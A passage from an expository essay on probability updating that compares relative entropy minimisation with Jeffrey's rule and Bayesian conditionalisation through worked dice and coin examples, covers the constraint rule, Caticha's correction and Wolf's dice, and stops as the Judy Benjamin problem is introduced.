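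Without it, the person's beliefs about the two coins can depend on whether she reads the reports one after the other or together. Suppose she reads the report on the first coin before the report on the second. Each report gives a new probability for one event, so every f-divergence agrees with Jeffrey's rule. In the order of the first table, her probabilities go from four quarters to 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, and then to 0.49, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09. The first coin still has a 0.7 chance of heads, so her final table satisfies both reports. If she instead reads the reports together and minimises Σp², she gets 0.45, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.05.

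Transitivity isn't enough by itself. Minimising the squared distance from the prior, which some philosophers defend on grounds of accuracy, gives the 0.45 table in both cases but violates Jeffrey's rule.

### Which premise to accept

If two systems are known to be independent, treating them jointly should give the same result as treating them separately. This requirement is hard to reject, but every value of η satisfies it. Requiring updates to preserve independence by default does single out relative entropy, but it is a weak argument against someone who prefers another η, because it assumes what that person denies.

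Korbel warns against inferring that two systems are independent merely because the constraints on them are separate. He is right that separate reports about two coins are no evidence that the coins are unconnected. But someone whose prior already includes the belief that they are unconnected doesn't have to infer it from the reports. She only has to decide whether the reports give her a reason to abandon it. The warning has more force when the uniform prior is just a starting point for someone with no view about the coins, because treating them as independent then gives her a definite opinion she didn't have before.

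For someone who does have a prior, updating in stages provides a better argument than a separate premise about independence, because it doesn't require assuming that independence should be preserved. If information fixes the new distribution of each system, Jeffrey's rule changes any product prior q₁q₂ first to P₁q₂ and then to P₁P₂. If it makes no difference whether the information arrives in one message or two, the posterior must be P₁P₂ in both cases. One could object that the joint arrival of two reports suggests the systems are connected, but that would be additional information, which the person should state as a constraint.

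Someone assigning her first probabilities has no earlier stage to be consistent with, so this argument doesn't apply to her. She could adopt another η, but she would have to choose its sign, which determines whether heads on one coin makes heads on the other more or less likely. If she knows nothing about a connection, she has no basis for that choice. If she suspects one, she can put it in the prior. Suppose she thinks the coins tend to match, and gives probability 0.3 to two heads, 0.3 to two tails and 0.2 to each mixed result. After she learns that each coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, minimising D gives 0.527 for two heads, 0.173 for each mixed result and 0.127 for two tails. The first coin then has a 0.75 chance of heads if the second lands heads and a 0.58 chance if it lands tails, so the connection she suspected remains.

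## Agreement and conflict with conditionalisation

The relative entropy update reduces to conditionalisation when the only constraint is that an event is certain. The two rules can disagree when earlier constraints still apply, and philosophers dispute which rule is wrong in those cases.

### An event that becomes certain

The philosopher P. M. Williams showed in 1980, in *Bayesian Conditionalisation and the Principle of Minimum Information*, that conditionalisation is a special case of minimising D. The result follows from the chain rule, with the event E and its complement as the two cells. If E must have probability 1, the complement contributes nothing, and the chain rule becomes

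D(p‖q) = −log q(E) + D(p(·|E)‖q(·|E))

Only the last term depends on the choice of p. It is zero when the probabilities conditional on E keep their prior values, which is what conditionalisation requires. The relative entropy of the updated distribution with respect to the prior is then −log q(E), which is larger when E had a lower prior probability.

Suppose someone holds the maximum entropy probabilities for the Brandeis die and learns that a throw landed even. Her probabilities for two, four and six were 0.079, 0.165 and 0.347, which add up to 0.592. Conditionalisation divides each by this total, giving 0.133, 0.280 and 0.587. The relative entropy D of the new probabilities with respect to the old ones is 0.525. The expected number of spots rises from 4.5 to 4.91, so the new probabilities no longer satisfy the constraint that produced the old ones.

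### Data about an unknown quantity

Scientists mostly use Bayesian methods to learn about something they can't observe from data they can. Caticha and Giffin distinguish Bayes' theorem from Bayes' rule. The theorem is an identity between probabilities that a person holds at one time:

q(θ|x) = q(θ)q(x|θ)/q(x)

Here θ is the unknown quantity, x is the data, and the likelihood q(x|θ) is the probability of the data given θ. Bayes' rule goes beyond the theorem by updating beliefs. After observing the value x′, we adopt q(θ|x′) as the new probability of θ.

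Deriving that step requires taking pairs (x, θ) as the outcomes. Before the observation the person knows neither x nor θ, so her prior is the joint distribution q(x, θ) = q(θ)q(x|θ), which includes the likelihood. Observing x′ fixes its probability at 1 but does not constrain the probabilities of θ given x′. Minimising D keeps these at their prior values, for the same reason as with a single event, so the new probability of θ is q(θ|x′).

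Suppose a bag contains fair dice and loaded dice that land six half the time, and a person who draws one gives it a 0.2 chance of being loaded. Her joint prior for the die and its next throw is:

| | Six | Any other face | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.133 | 0.667 | 0.8 |
| Loaded | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.233 | 0.767 | 1 |

If the throw lands six, the probabilities in the second column become zero and those in the first are scaled up to sum to one. The die is then fair with probability 0.571 and loaded with probability 0.429. A prior over only the two kinds of die would not have been enough, because "the throw landed six" cannot be expressed as a constraint on that distribution.

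For a continuous measurement, Caticha and Giffin impose a constraint, with its own Lagrange multiplier, for each possible value of x. The posterior is the joint prior times a factor that depends only on x, so the probabilities of θ given x do not change. The relative entropy D is infinite for an exact reading, so one has to treat the result as the limit of increasingly precise readings.

The derivation shows that the two methods are compatible, but it only weakly supports conditionalisation. Caticha writes that his method "is designed to include Bayesian inference as a special case". His first criterion, that information about one region should not change the probabilities conditional on another, already implies conditionalisation, so someone who doubted the rule would doubt the criterion too.

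### Uncertain data

A small change to the argument gives Jeffrey's rule. Suppose the new information fixes the probabilities of a set of exclusive alternatives. By the chain rule, D is then a constant plus the average relative entropy within the alternatives. That average is smallest, at zero, when the probabilities conditional on each alternative stay the same, as Jeffrey's rule requires.

If the person with the bag only glimpses the throw, she might give a six a probability of 0.7. The die had a 0.429 chance of being loaded given a six and a 0.130 chance given any other face, so its new probability of being loaded is 0.7 × 0.429 + 0.3 × 0.130 = 0.339.

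Measures of change other than relative entropy also lead to Jeffrey's rule. In *Quantum Bayes' rule and Petz transpose map from the minimum change principle*, Bai, Buscemi and Scarani (2024) list among them the Pearson divergence and the Hellinger distance between the old and new joint distributions.

Physicists have never agreed on a quantum version of Bayes' rule, and Bai and colleagues set out to find one. Quantum theory has no direct counterpart of the joint distribution, so they represent a process and its input by a single quantum state of two systems. They then look for the reverse process whose state is most similar to this one, measured by fidelity, which is 1 for identical states. Under mild conditions there is exactly one such process. It matches an earlier proposal, the Petz transpose map, whenever the output expected from the prior commutes with the newly reported output, meaning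 that their matrices have the same product in either order. If they don't commute, the best reverse process depends on the new information, whereas Jeffrey's rule keeps the conditional probabilities fixed whatever the information is.

Liu and Wilde (2026), in *Unifying quantum measurement constructions via a relative-entropy minimum change principle*, apply quantum relative entropy to measuring a quantum state to infer which signal produced it. When all the states commute, Bayes' rule is the only solution. In general, the best measurement depends on a reference state that the user has to choose.

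### Data and an expected value together

A person may have both an observation and an expected value to take into account. Giffin and Caticha (2007), in *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, require the posterior to give the observed data probability 1 and also to give a function f(θ) the expected value F. Minimising D under both constraints yields

p(θ) ∝ q(θ) q(x′|θ) exp(−λf(θ))

This is Bayes' rule multiplied by an exponential factor. The value of λ depends on the data as well as on F, and λ = 0 gives ordinary Bayesian updating.

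Suppose a workshop makes three kinds of coin, whose chances of landing heads are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Someone picks up a coin and thinks it equally likely to be of each kind. She may then learn that the coin landed heads, that the expected chance of heads is 0.6, or both.

| Probability of each kind | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Expected chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
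| Heads only | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.620 |
| Expected chance only | 0.181 | 0.305 | 0.514 | 0.600 |
| Expected chance, then heads | 0.060 | 0.254 | 0.686 | 0.688 |
| Both together | 0.159 | 0.349 | 0.492 | 0.600 |

The order of the updates matters. If she imposes the expected chance first and then conditionalises on heads, the expected chance rises to 0.688. If she conditionalises first and then imposes the expected chance, she gets the last row, the same result as imposing both at once. Reweighting can't give tails a positive probability again, so the observation still holds after later updates. Conditionalising can change an expected value, which then has to be imposed again.

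The order of two observations, by contrast, doesn't matter, because they concern separate variables. The result of a second toss, for example, doesn't change the result of the first.

Some critics consider this dependence on order a defect of the method. Giffin and Caticha reply that the same constraints in a different order amount to different information. They recommend applying constraints in sequence when the new one replaces the old, and together when both remain valid. The user can't tell from the mathematics which case applies, and has to know what each constraint is about.

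Giffin and Caticha use a dice factory to illustrate the choice between imposing constraints in sequence and imposing them together. The factory's loaded dice vary, but on average a two is twice as likely as a five. A customer buys one die and tosses it repeatedly. Her die may be unusual, so she should use the factory average to form a prior and then update on her tosses, even if the result no longer satisfies the average. A quality engineer tosses randomly chosen dice to learn about the factory's whole output. Giffin and Caticha say that he should impose the average and the data together, because both concern the factory.

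The customer's case is persuasive, but the engineer's isn't. Suppose the workshop's coins land heads 60 per cent of the time overall, and an engineer tosses one at random. The toss has a 0.6 chance of heads whatever the mix of kinds, so a head is no evidence about the mix. Yet imposing both constraints lowers the share of 0.8 coins from 0.514 to 0.492. The formula describes beliefs about the particular coin he tossed, and once that coin has landed heads, its expected chance of heads should no longer be 0.6. The case for imposing both constraints is better if a trusted colleague, who has also seen the toss, reports that the expected chance for this coin is 0.6.

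### The die that lands odd

Seidenfeld's 1986 paper shows when keeping old constraints agrees with conditionalising. Someone starts with a prior q, accepts one or more expected values as constraints, and arrives at p. She then learns that E is true. She could conditionalise p on E, or return to q and minimise D under all the constraints, old and new. The two procedures agree if and only if p(·|E) still satisfies the old constraints.

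The second half is immediate, since an answer that keeps the old constraints must satisfy them. For the first half, the Pythagorean identity implies that D from q and D from p rank the distributions with the required expected values in the same order. Among all distributions that make E certain, p(·|E) is the closest to p. If p(·|E) also has the required expected values, it must be the closest to q among the distributions that have those values and make E certain.

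A die roll illustrates what happens when the condition fails. Someone accepts that the expected number of spots is 3.5 and gives each face a probability of 1/6. She then learns that the die landed on an odd number.

| | 1 | 3 | 5 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalisation | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3.0 |
| Keeping the expected value at 3.5 | 0.216 | 0.318 | 0.466 | 3.5 |

If the expected value is kept, each odd face is 1.468 times as probable as the one before. The even faces raised the average, so without them the five needs a higher probability to keep the average the same. Relative entropy is compatible with both rows. If she updates from 1/6 on each face and the only constraint is that the result is odd, minimising D gives each odd face a probability of 1/3.

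### What the expected value describes

Which row is right depends on what the number 3.5 meant. It may have been the expected result given what she knew before the roll. Learning that the result is odd makes that expectation out of date, just as seeing a coin land heads does to its earlier probability of 1/2. In that case, she should give each odd face a probability of 1/3.

The number may instead be the die's long-run average of 3.5. That average still holds after this throw, but it is a fact about many throws. If she takes the die to be fair, she should give each odd face probability 1/3 on the throw that landed odd, and each face probability 1/6 on the next one.

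The other row is correct if someone she trusts has seen that the die landed odd, knows something more about the result, and reports an expected value of 3.5 for this throw. She should then apply both constraints at once.

Some observations are incompatible with a constraint on the expected value of a single throw. Suppose the constraint sets the expected value at 3.5, and an agent learns that the die landed five. A distribution that makes five certain has an expected value of 5. No face equals 3.5, so someone who insisted on keeping the constraint could never accept the result of the throw.

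If she keeps the constraint, she can also predict how she will change her mind. If the die lands even, the same calculation gives two, four and six probabilities of 0.466, 0.318 and 0.216. So her probability for "one or six", which is 1/3 before the throw, will fall to 0.216 whether she learns "odd" or "even". Before the throw she would pay £33.33 for a bet that pays £100 on a one or a six. After hearing either answer she would sell it for £21.62, and lose £11.71 for certain.

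She might object that she knew all along that a trusted source would report 3.5 in either case. But then she had more information at the start than an average of 3.5. She knew that the expected value was 3.5 given an odd result and also 3.5 given an even one. Starting from a fair die, minimising D under both of these constraints gives:

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.108 | 0.233 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.233 | 0.108 |

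Conditionalising this distribution on "odd" gives 0.216, 0.318 and 0.466. Once the starting probabilities include everything she knew, the two procedures agree, and her probability for "one or six" no longer shifts in a direction she can foresee.

### Williamson's case against conditionalisation

Jon Williamson argues in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian Conditionalisation and Voluntarism* (2009) that such conflicts are a reason to reject conditionalisation, whereas critics had held them against maximum entropy. On his view, a person's beliefs at any time should fit all the evidence she has at that time and otherwise be as noncommittal as possible. Each time her evidence changes, she works out the maximum entropy distribution afresh instead of revising her old probabilities. If the expected value of 3.5 is still part of her evidence after the die lands odd, then giving each odd face probability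 1/3, as conditionalisation does, contradicts her evidence.

He also considers evidence that does more than make an event certain. Suppose someone learns that dice from a certain batch land six 40 per cent of the time, and that her die is from that batch. Her earlier probability of a six, conditional on this, was only 0.25. Under conditionalisation, she should adopt 0.25, although she now has good evidence for 0.4.

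A Bayesian can answer that her mistake was the earlier 0.25. She should have given a six a probability of 0.4 on that supposition, and conditionalisation would then have given the right result. This is a good answer if she had considered the possibility beforehand. It helps less with evidence she had never thought of, because she had no conditional probability for it. Williamson's method can still give an answer in that case.

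Bayesians often defend conditionalisation with bets like the one on "one or six", since a bookmaker who knows that someone will break the rule can arrange bets that she is sure to lose. Williamson argues that in some circumstances a bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit however a person changes her degrees of belief, so a sure loss over time doesn't show that she changed them irrationally. If he is right, the loss of £11.71 isn't decisive. It would still be odd for her to know in advance that she will think a one or a six less likely and not lower its probability now.

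Williamson's principle that beliefs should fit current evidence is hard to dispute, but it counts against conditionalisation in the die example only if 3.5 is still evidence about this throw. A report made before the throw by someone who didn't know the result is no longer evidence about it afterwards. Conditionalising on "odd" is wrong for a person who receives a fresh report, but she has learned more than "odd".

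### Expected values as limits on the prior

Williams, Caticha and Giffin treat Bayes' rule as a special case of entropy methods. Foley and Scharfenaker (2024), in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, reverse this relation by starting from Bayes' theorem. In their approach, expected values restrict the prior and observations enter through the likelihood.

Each hypothesis h is a complete set of frequencies, such as the proportions of colours in an urn. Its prior weight is proportional to exp(H(h)), which favours high entropy, but hypotheses that violate an expected-value constraint get little or no weight. The constraint can hold exactly or within some tolerance, and if its value is unknown, that value gets a prior too. After N observations with relative frequencies d, one multiplies each hypothesis's weight by a likelihood proportional to exp(−N·D(d‖h)).

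For the die, each hypothesis is a list of six long-run frequencies, and the constraint excludes every list that gives an average throw other than 3.5. No sequence of throws can bring an excluded list back, so the constraint holds permanently for the die. The probabilities for a particular throw still obey conditionalisation, and their expected value need not stay at 3.5 after the throw lands odd. This makes precise the reading on which 3.5 is a lasting property of the die. Giffin and Caticha's constraint is looser because it fixes only the average over the hypotheses, so individual hypotheses can violate it.

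Foley and Scharfenaker recover the maximum entropy answer when the prior has a sharp peak at the distribution with the highest entropy. They expect this near statistical equilibrium, as in a gas with very many particles. For a single die, exp(H), where H is the entropy, is nearly flat. It is 6 for a fair die, 5.02 for the Brandeis distribution and 1 for a die that always lands on the same face. Under such a prior over dice that average 3.5, learning that a throw landed odd need not give one, three and five a probability of a third each. These dice can land three up to five-sixths of the time but one at most half the time, so a broad spread of hypotheses makes a three more likely than a one. The sharp peak has to come from something other than Bayes' theorem, and the prior's preference for high entropy rests on Jaynes's original argument that it adds the least information.

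## What a constraint says: expected values, sample averages and relevant quantities

Most of the examples so far started with a given constraint, such as an expected value of 4.5 spots. In practice, people usually have records of throws, sales or measurements rather than expected values, and must decide which quantity to constrain and what value to give it. A bad decision spoils the answer even if the rest of the calculation is correct.

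### Information as whatever constrains belief

In *Entropic Inference*, Caticha (2012) defines information as "that which affects rational beliefs". Constraints are information in this sense because they change beliefs under the relative entropy update. A drawback of this definition is that, contrary to ordinary speech, a false statement counts as information if a rational person accepts it. Someone who is falsely told that a fair die has an expected value of 4.5, and believes it, makes the same update as someone who is truthfully told this about a loaded die.

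The Pythagorean identity shows how much depends on the constraint being true. Let r be the die's real long-run frequencies, q the uniform prior and p the Brandeis distribution, whose relative entropy from q is 0.178. If r really has an average of 4.5, then

D(r‖p) = D(r‖q) − 0.178

so the update brings her closer to the truth by 0.178, whatever else is true of the die. If the die is fair, her prior was exactly right, and the update puts her at a distance of 0.193 from the truth.

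A true constraint can still leave someone's probabilities far from the actual frequencies. A die that lands only on four and five, equally often, has an average of 4.5. If someone starts with equal probabilities for the six faces and updates on that average by maximum entropy, the relative entropy of the die's frequencies from her probabilities falls only from 1.099 to 0.921.

Accepting a constraint is therefore a judgement made before the update, and minimising D can't correct it if it's wrong. Caticha agrees that such judgements are subjective, but thinks they can still be objectively right or wrong, depending on whether the predictions succeed.

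### Relevance and value

Caticha discusses an objection to Jaynes's advice to assume only the information one has. Physicists maximise entropy with a constraint on a body's expected energy, but they almost never know that value, so the constraint can't be information they have. His answer distinguishes knowing that the quantity f is relevant to the problem from knowing its expected value F.

| Case | f known to be relevant? | F known? | Result of the maximum entropy rule |
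|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | One distribution of exponential form |
| B | Yes | No | A family of exponential form, with λ still to be estimated |
| C | No | Yes | One distribution of exponential form |
| D | No | No | The uniform distribution |

Suppose a factory drills out the pips of its dice. The side with six pips loses the most material, so the die is lighter there and lands six up slightly too often. An inspector knows that this is the only defect and that it makes the chances rise steadily from one to six. She also knows from the factory's very long tests that the expected number of pips is 3.6. This is case A. The rule gives probabilities that rise from 0.153 for a one to 0.181 for a six, and she has good reason to rely on them.

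A colleague who knows about the drilling but hasn't seen the test results is in case B. He can conclude that each face's probability is some fixed multiple of the one before, and then estimate the multiple by throwing the die. Caticha considers this the most common situation in physics. Someone who knows that a body is in thermal equilibrium knows that its expected energy is the relevant quantity, and can find λ by measuring the temperature. The constraint is justified because the expected energy is relevant, whether or not anyone knows its value.

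In case C, a stranger hears that the expected number of spots is 3.6 and knows nothing about how the factory makes the dice. She assigns the same probabilities as the inspector, but has much less reason to trust them, since many other defects could produce an average of 3.6. Caticha says her predictions are the best available in her circumstances but may still be bad.

In case D, someone knows only that the number of spots on the die has some expected value. The square of that number also has an expected value, as does any other function of it. Nothing singles out one of these expected values, so Caticha recommends ignoring them all and keeping the uniform distribution. He uses this to answer a well-known paradox about averaging over an unknown expected value.

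Reliable predictions also need a complete set of constraints, one that includes everything relevant to the question. A set can be complete for one question but not another. For example, the expected energy of a gas is enough to work out its temperature but almost useless for finding a particular molecule. Caticha offers no general test for completeness, but he cites Jaynes's suggestion that if an experiment gives the same large-scale result every time, the details that differed between runs can't matter for predicting that result. Physicists have repeated their experiments on gases often enough to apply this test, but someone who has only one reported average for a die can't. Van Enk (2014), in *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics*, argues that statistical mechanics also relies on physical properties that the dice problem lacks.

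### Why should a past average fix today's expected value?

The constraint rule sets an expected value equal to the average observed in a sample. Suppose a factory manager finds that orders for red widgets have averaged 25 a day over the past year. Under the rule, he sets the expected value of today's orders to 25 and then maximises entropy.

If he picked one of the past days at random, the expected number of orders on that day would be 25. But today isn't one of those days, so he needs some assumption that connects them. If he treats the days as independent, with chances he already knows, the record should not change his expectations. If he thinks every day has the same chances but doesn't know what they are, the record is evidence about them, and he could put a prior over the possible chances and apply Bayes' theorem. Jaynes himself warned that the results of many tosses of a die depend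 on how it is tossed as well as on the die, so even a long record may be a poor guide if the conditions change.

A three-sided die shows how the two methods compare. Suppose its faces score 1, 2 and 3, and that the average over an enormous number of throws was 2.5. Someone who began by treating every set of chances as equally probable can now rule out those with a different expected value. In the sets that remain, the chance of a one is anywhere from 0 to 0.25, the chance of a two is 0.5 minus twice that, and the chance of a three is 0.5 plus it. Averaging over them gives her probabilities for the next throw:

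| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem with a uniform prior over chances | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| Constraint rule and maximum entropy | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |

Both have an expected value of 2.5 because the sample is large enough to determine it. They divide the rest of the probability slightly differently, and a different prior over the chances would give a third answer.

Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, criticises the rule used to turn data into constraints. Discussions of maximum entropy usually take constraints as given, but in applications people start with data and need such a rule. Uffink points out that several rules are possible and that they can lead to very different probabilities. For example, if a coin is tossed once and lands heads, the usual rule sets the expected share of heads to 1 and so makes tails impossible.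 One could instead require only that the expected share be at least some lower limit. Maximum entropy then gives heads a probability of 1/2 or the limit, whichever is higher.

Uffink also argues that the choice of rule for deriving constraints from data is crucial to the dispute over whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditionalisation. In the case of the die that landed odd, people who use different rules will disagree about whether to keep the expected value of 3.5 after learning the result was odd.

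### Jaynes's defence and Caticha's correction

Jaynes defended the constraint rule with an argument from likelihood, which Uffink found unsatisfactory and Caticha later corrected. Suppose f is known to be relevant, so that each of n independent throws has a distribution of exponential form with the same unknown λ. The probability of the data is then proportional to exp(−nλf̄)/Zⁿ, where f̄ is the sample average of f. This probability is highest when λ makes the expected value of f equal to f̄. The constraint rule is therefore maximum likelihood applied to distributions of exponential form.

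The most likely value of λ need not be the most probable one, since that also depends on the prior p(λ). Including it and taking logarithms gives

log p(λ|data) = log p(λ) − n log Z − nλf̄ + constant

At the peak the derivative with respect to λ is zero. Since −∂log Z/∂λ is the expected value ⟨f⟩, we get

∂log p(λ)/∂λ + n⟨f⟩ − nf̄ = 0

and hence Caticha's correction:

⟨f⟩ = f̄ − (1/n)·∂log p(λ)/∂λ

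The correction shrinks as n grows, so the constraint rule is safe for large samples, but the prior can matter a lot for small ones.

For a coin, let f be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so that ⟨f⟩ is the chance of heads, θ. If every chance is equally probable at first, the derivative of log p(λ) works out as 2θ − 1. With r heads in n tosses, the equation becomes θ = r/n − (2θ − 1)/n, and its solution is

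θ = (r + 1)/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After a single toss that lands heads, it gives heads a probability of 2/3, while the constraint rule gives a probability of 1. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, Laplace's rule gives 0.6996 and the constraint rule gives 0.7.

The correction vanishes if p(λ) is flat. For the coin, a flat prior over λ is proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)] as a prior over θ, which Jaynes had derived for an unknown chance of success. So the constraint rule matches a specific prior, which strongly favours coins that nearly always land the same way, and few people hold that view of an ordinary coin.

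The die example has to be solved numerically. Suppose a person thinks a die is probably close to fair, so her prior for λ is a Gaussian centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. This makes her about 95 per cent sure that the expected number of spots is between 2.9 and 4.1. The derivative of log p(λ) is then −100λ, and for a sample that averages 4.5, the correction becomes ⟨f⟩ = 4.5 + 100λ/n.

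| Number of throws | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Constraint rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | −0.077 | −0.263 | −0.356 | −0.371 |
| Expected number of spots | 3.73 | 4.24 | 4.46 | 4.50 |
| Probability of a six | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

After ten throws she should still expect a value close to 3.5, because a nearly fair die can easily average 4.5 over so few throws. After a thousand, the constraint rule is a good approximation. These figures use only the most probable λ. Strictly, she should average over all possible values of λ to predict the next throw, which matters most when n is small.

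The correction depends on n, the number of tosses, which the Brandeis problem gives only as "many". Jaynes's answer would hardly change if n were in the thousands, but it could be quite inaccurate if n were twenty.

Cheeseman and Stutz (2005), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, list three ways Jaynes considered handling an uncertain average. He could ignore the uncertainty, extend the method to uncertain constraints, or add a constraint on the variance. He dismissed the second as ad hoc and preferred the third. Cheeseman and Stutz reply that this variance belongs to the expected value, so constraining it doesn't restrict the probabilities of the faces. Even if it did, the result would be a single distribution with no indication of how uncertain it was.

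Cheeseman and Stutz defend the option that Jaynes dismissed, which is to assign a probability to each possible expected value and find the maximum entropy distribution for each. For the three-sided die, an expected score of 2.3 gives a three a probability of 0.49, and an expected score of 2.7 gives it 0.75. Someone who is unsure where the expected score lies between those values should be just as unsure about the probability of a three. They add that this method handles only uncertainty about a constraint's value and doesn't help if an important constraint is missing.

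### Data do not select the function

The correction assumes that f is relevant. Caticha argues that data alone can never supply this assumption, because someone who knows the throws also knows their squares, their cubes and every other function of them, along with the average of each. Suppose ten throws of a die give 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6. The average is 4.5 and the average square is 21.7. The constraint rule gives different answers depending on which averages one uses:

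| Averages constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Spots and their square | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Every function | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With only the first average as a constraint, a six is the most probable face. Adding the second average makes a five the most probable. Constraining the average of every function reproduces the observed frequencies exactly, so after only ten throws the person becomes certain that a one will never come up. Maximizing entropy then has no effect, because only one distribution satisfies the constraints.

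Caticha concludes that someone who has only data gets no answer from the method, rather than a wrong one, because she has no constraint to impose. But she may be able to use Bayes' theorem instead, as Mohammad-Djafari does in *Yet Another Analysis of Dice Problems* when the number of times each face came up is known. With a uniform prior over the chances of the six faces, the ten throws above give a probability of 1/16 for a one and 5/16 for a five. When only the mean is reported, without the number of throws, he finds the Bayesian calculation intractable and uses maximum entropy. He also warns against updating on the same report twice. A distribution obtained by constraining an average already incorporates that average, so it can't serve as a prior for updating on it again.

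Caticha allows one exception, which is that if the question is about f itself, the expected value of f must be relevant to it. In *The Relation of Bias with Risk in Empirically Constrained Inferences*, Sakthivadivel (2025) works with a function of this kind, a loss function that measures how bad each mistake is when a rule sorts items into classes. Someone measures the rule's average loss and wants to infer how the true classes are distributed. Sakthivadivel proves that, in the limit of infinitely many samples, minimising relative entropy subject to the measured loss is optimal.

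Another theorem in his paper connects bias with risk by showing that the expected loss falls as the correlation between an item and its class rises. A method of inference that adds correlations the data don't support can therefore make the sorting rule look more accurate than it is. He also extends the approach to an uncertain loss by giving a model less weight the further its expected loss is from the average of the measurements.

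This is a good reason to use relative entropy once the loss function and the reference distribution are settled. But it applies in the limit of large samples, where there was already little doubt about replacing an expected value with an average. Sakthivadivel also notes that the inference may be poor if the information is inadequate. For example, a sorting rule's error rate may be enough to compare it with another rule, but far too little to work out which items it gets wrong.

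### Wolf's dice

Jaynes's best example of choosing constraints uses real dice. Around the mid-nineteenth century, the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and recorded every result. The white die was clearly not fair. A fair die would show each face about 3,333 times, with a standard deviation of about 53, but Wolf's showed the six 3,932 times and the four only 2,841 times.

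Jaynes suggested two physical defects that such a die could have. One was the missing material in the pips, which favours high numbers. The other was an error in the die's length along one direction, since a maker can fairly easily cut a bar with a square cross-section but will find it harder to make the last cut at exactly the right length. The two faces at the ends would then come up too rarely if the die was too long, or too often if it was too short. In Wolf's data the rare faces are the three and the four, which are opposite each other.

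Each defect suggests a quantity to constrain. The pips suggest the number of spots, which averaged 3.5983, and the length suggests a function that equals 1 for a one, two, five or six and −2 for a three or four, which averaged 0.1393. The constraint rule is safe with 20,000 rolls, so Jaynes could use these averages as expected values. The table compares the predicted counts with Wolf's. The last column gives chi-squared, a standard measure of misfit that sums (observed − predicted)²/predicted over the faces.

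| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf's count | 3,246 | 3,449 | 2,897 | 2,841 | 3,635 | 3,932 | |
| No constraint | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 271 |
| Spots only | 3,059 | 3,164 | 3,272 | 3,384 | 3,500 | 3,621 | 199 |
| Length only | 3,566 | 3,566 | 2,869 | 2,869 | 3,566 | 3,566 | 72 |
| Both | 3,287 | 3,393 | 2,823 | 2,915 | 3,731 | 3,852 | 9.4 |

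The second row of predictions uses the same kind of constraint as the Brandeis problem, and it fits badly. The average number of spots is a relevant quantity for this die, and the sample is enormous, but the constraint, though true, is incomplete. Someone who knew only the average would predict far too many threes and fours. Gelman (2013), in *Popper and Jaynes*, says that a die example in Jaynes's book, where data contradict a model built from first principles, influenced his practice of rejecting models that disagree with the data.

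Whether 9.4 is a good fit depends on how many of the six counts were free to differ from the prediction. The counts must add up to 20,000, and Jaynes had used two averages from the same data, so the usual answer is three. A correct model would then fit at least this badly about one time in forty. Jaynes at first argued for five, which makes it about one in ten. In *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima* (1979), he admits that this "hastily concocted argument" had bothered him. If three is right, there may be a smaller defect still to find, though the two he proposed explain nearly all of the bias.

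While checking his figures, Jaynes noticed that N times the difference between the maximum entropy and the entropy of the observed frequencies was always half of chi-squared. This is because the difference equals the relative entropy of the observed frequencies from the predicted ones, when both satisfy the constraints. When the observed and predicted frequencies are close, this relative entropy is approximately half the sum of (observed − predicted)²/predicted, measured in frequencies. The entropy difference therefore measures misfit, and a large difference is a sign that a constraint is missing.

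*Wolf's Dice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, analyses the same counts with Bayes' theorem. If the die is fair, the probability of getting exactly these counts is 6.3 × 10⁻⁷⁰. If the die is biased and every set of chances is equally probable beforehand, it is 3.7 × 10⁻²⁰, which is higher by a factor of about 10⁵⁰. One can also build Jaynes's defects into a Bayesian model. In this model, the three and four are equally probable, as are the two and five. The one and six together are as probable as the two and five together, but the pips can make the six more or less common than the one. With uniform priors for the two unknown numbers, the probability of the counts is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, about 6,000 times higher than in the unrestricted model, because this model doesn't spread its probability over dice with implausible defects.

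The data did help Jaynes choose the constraints. The argument about the last cut implies that one pair of opposite faces will differ from the other two, but it doesn't identify the pair. Allowing for three possible pairs would reduce the factor of 6,000 to 2,000, which is still strong support for the physical explanation.

The support for maximising entropy is much weaker, because the Bayesian model contains the same two defects without using entropy. Minimising Σp² under Jaynes's two constraints also fits almost as well, with a chi-squared of 10.7, since all smooth ways of tilting the chances are nearly the same when the tilt is small. Getting a fit this good required knowledge of how people make dice.

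## Constraints on conditional probabilities: the Judy Benjamin problem

Information can fix a conditional probability instead of an average. The best-known objection to the relative entropy update comes from such a case. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher who had written sympathetically about the update, described the case in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981).

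The Judy Benjamin problem takes its story from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy, a soldier in the Blue Army, gets lost with her patrol during war games. The area is divided into Blue territory and Red territory, each with a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. Judy thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. She radios her own headquarters and describes what she remembers of the patrol's movements. The duty officer replies that he doesn't know whether they have strayed into Red territory, but that if they have, the probability is 3/4 that they are in its Headquarters Company area. Then the radio fails. What probability should Judy now assign to being in Blue territory?

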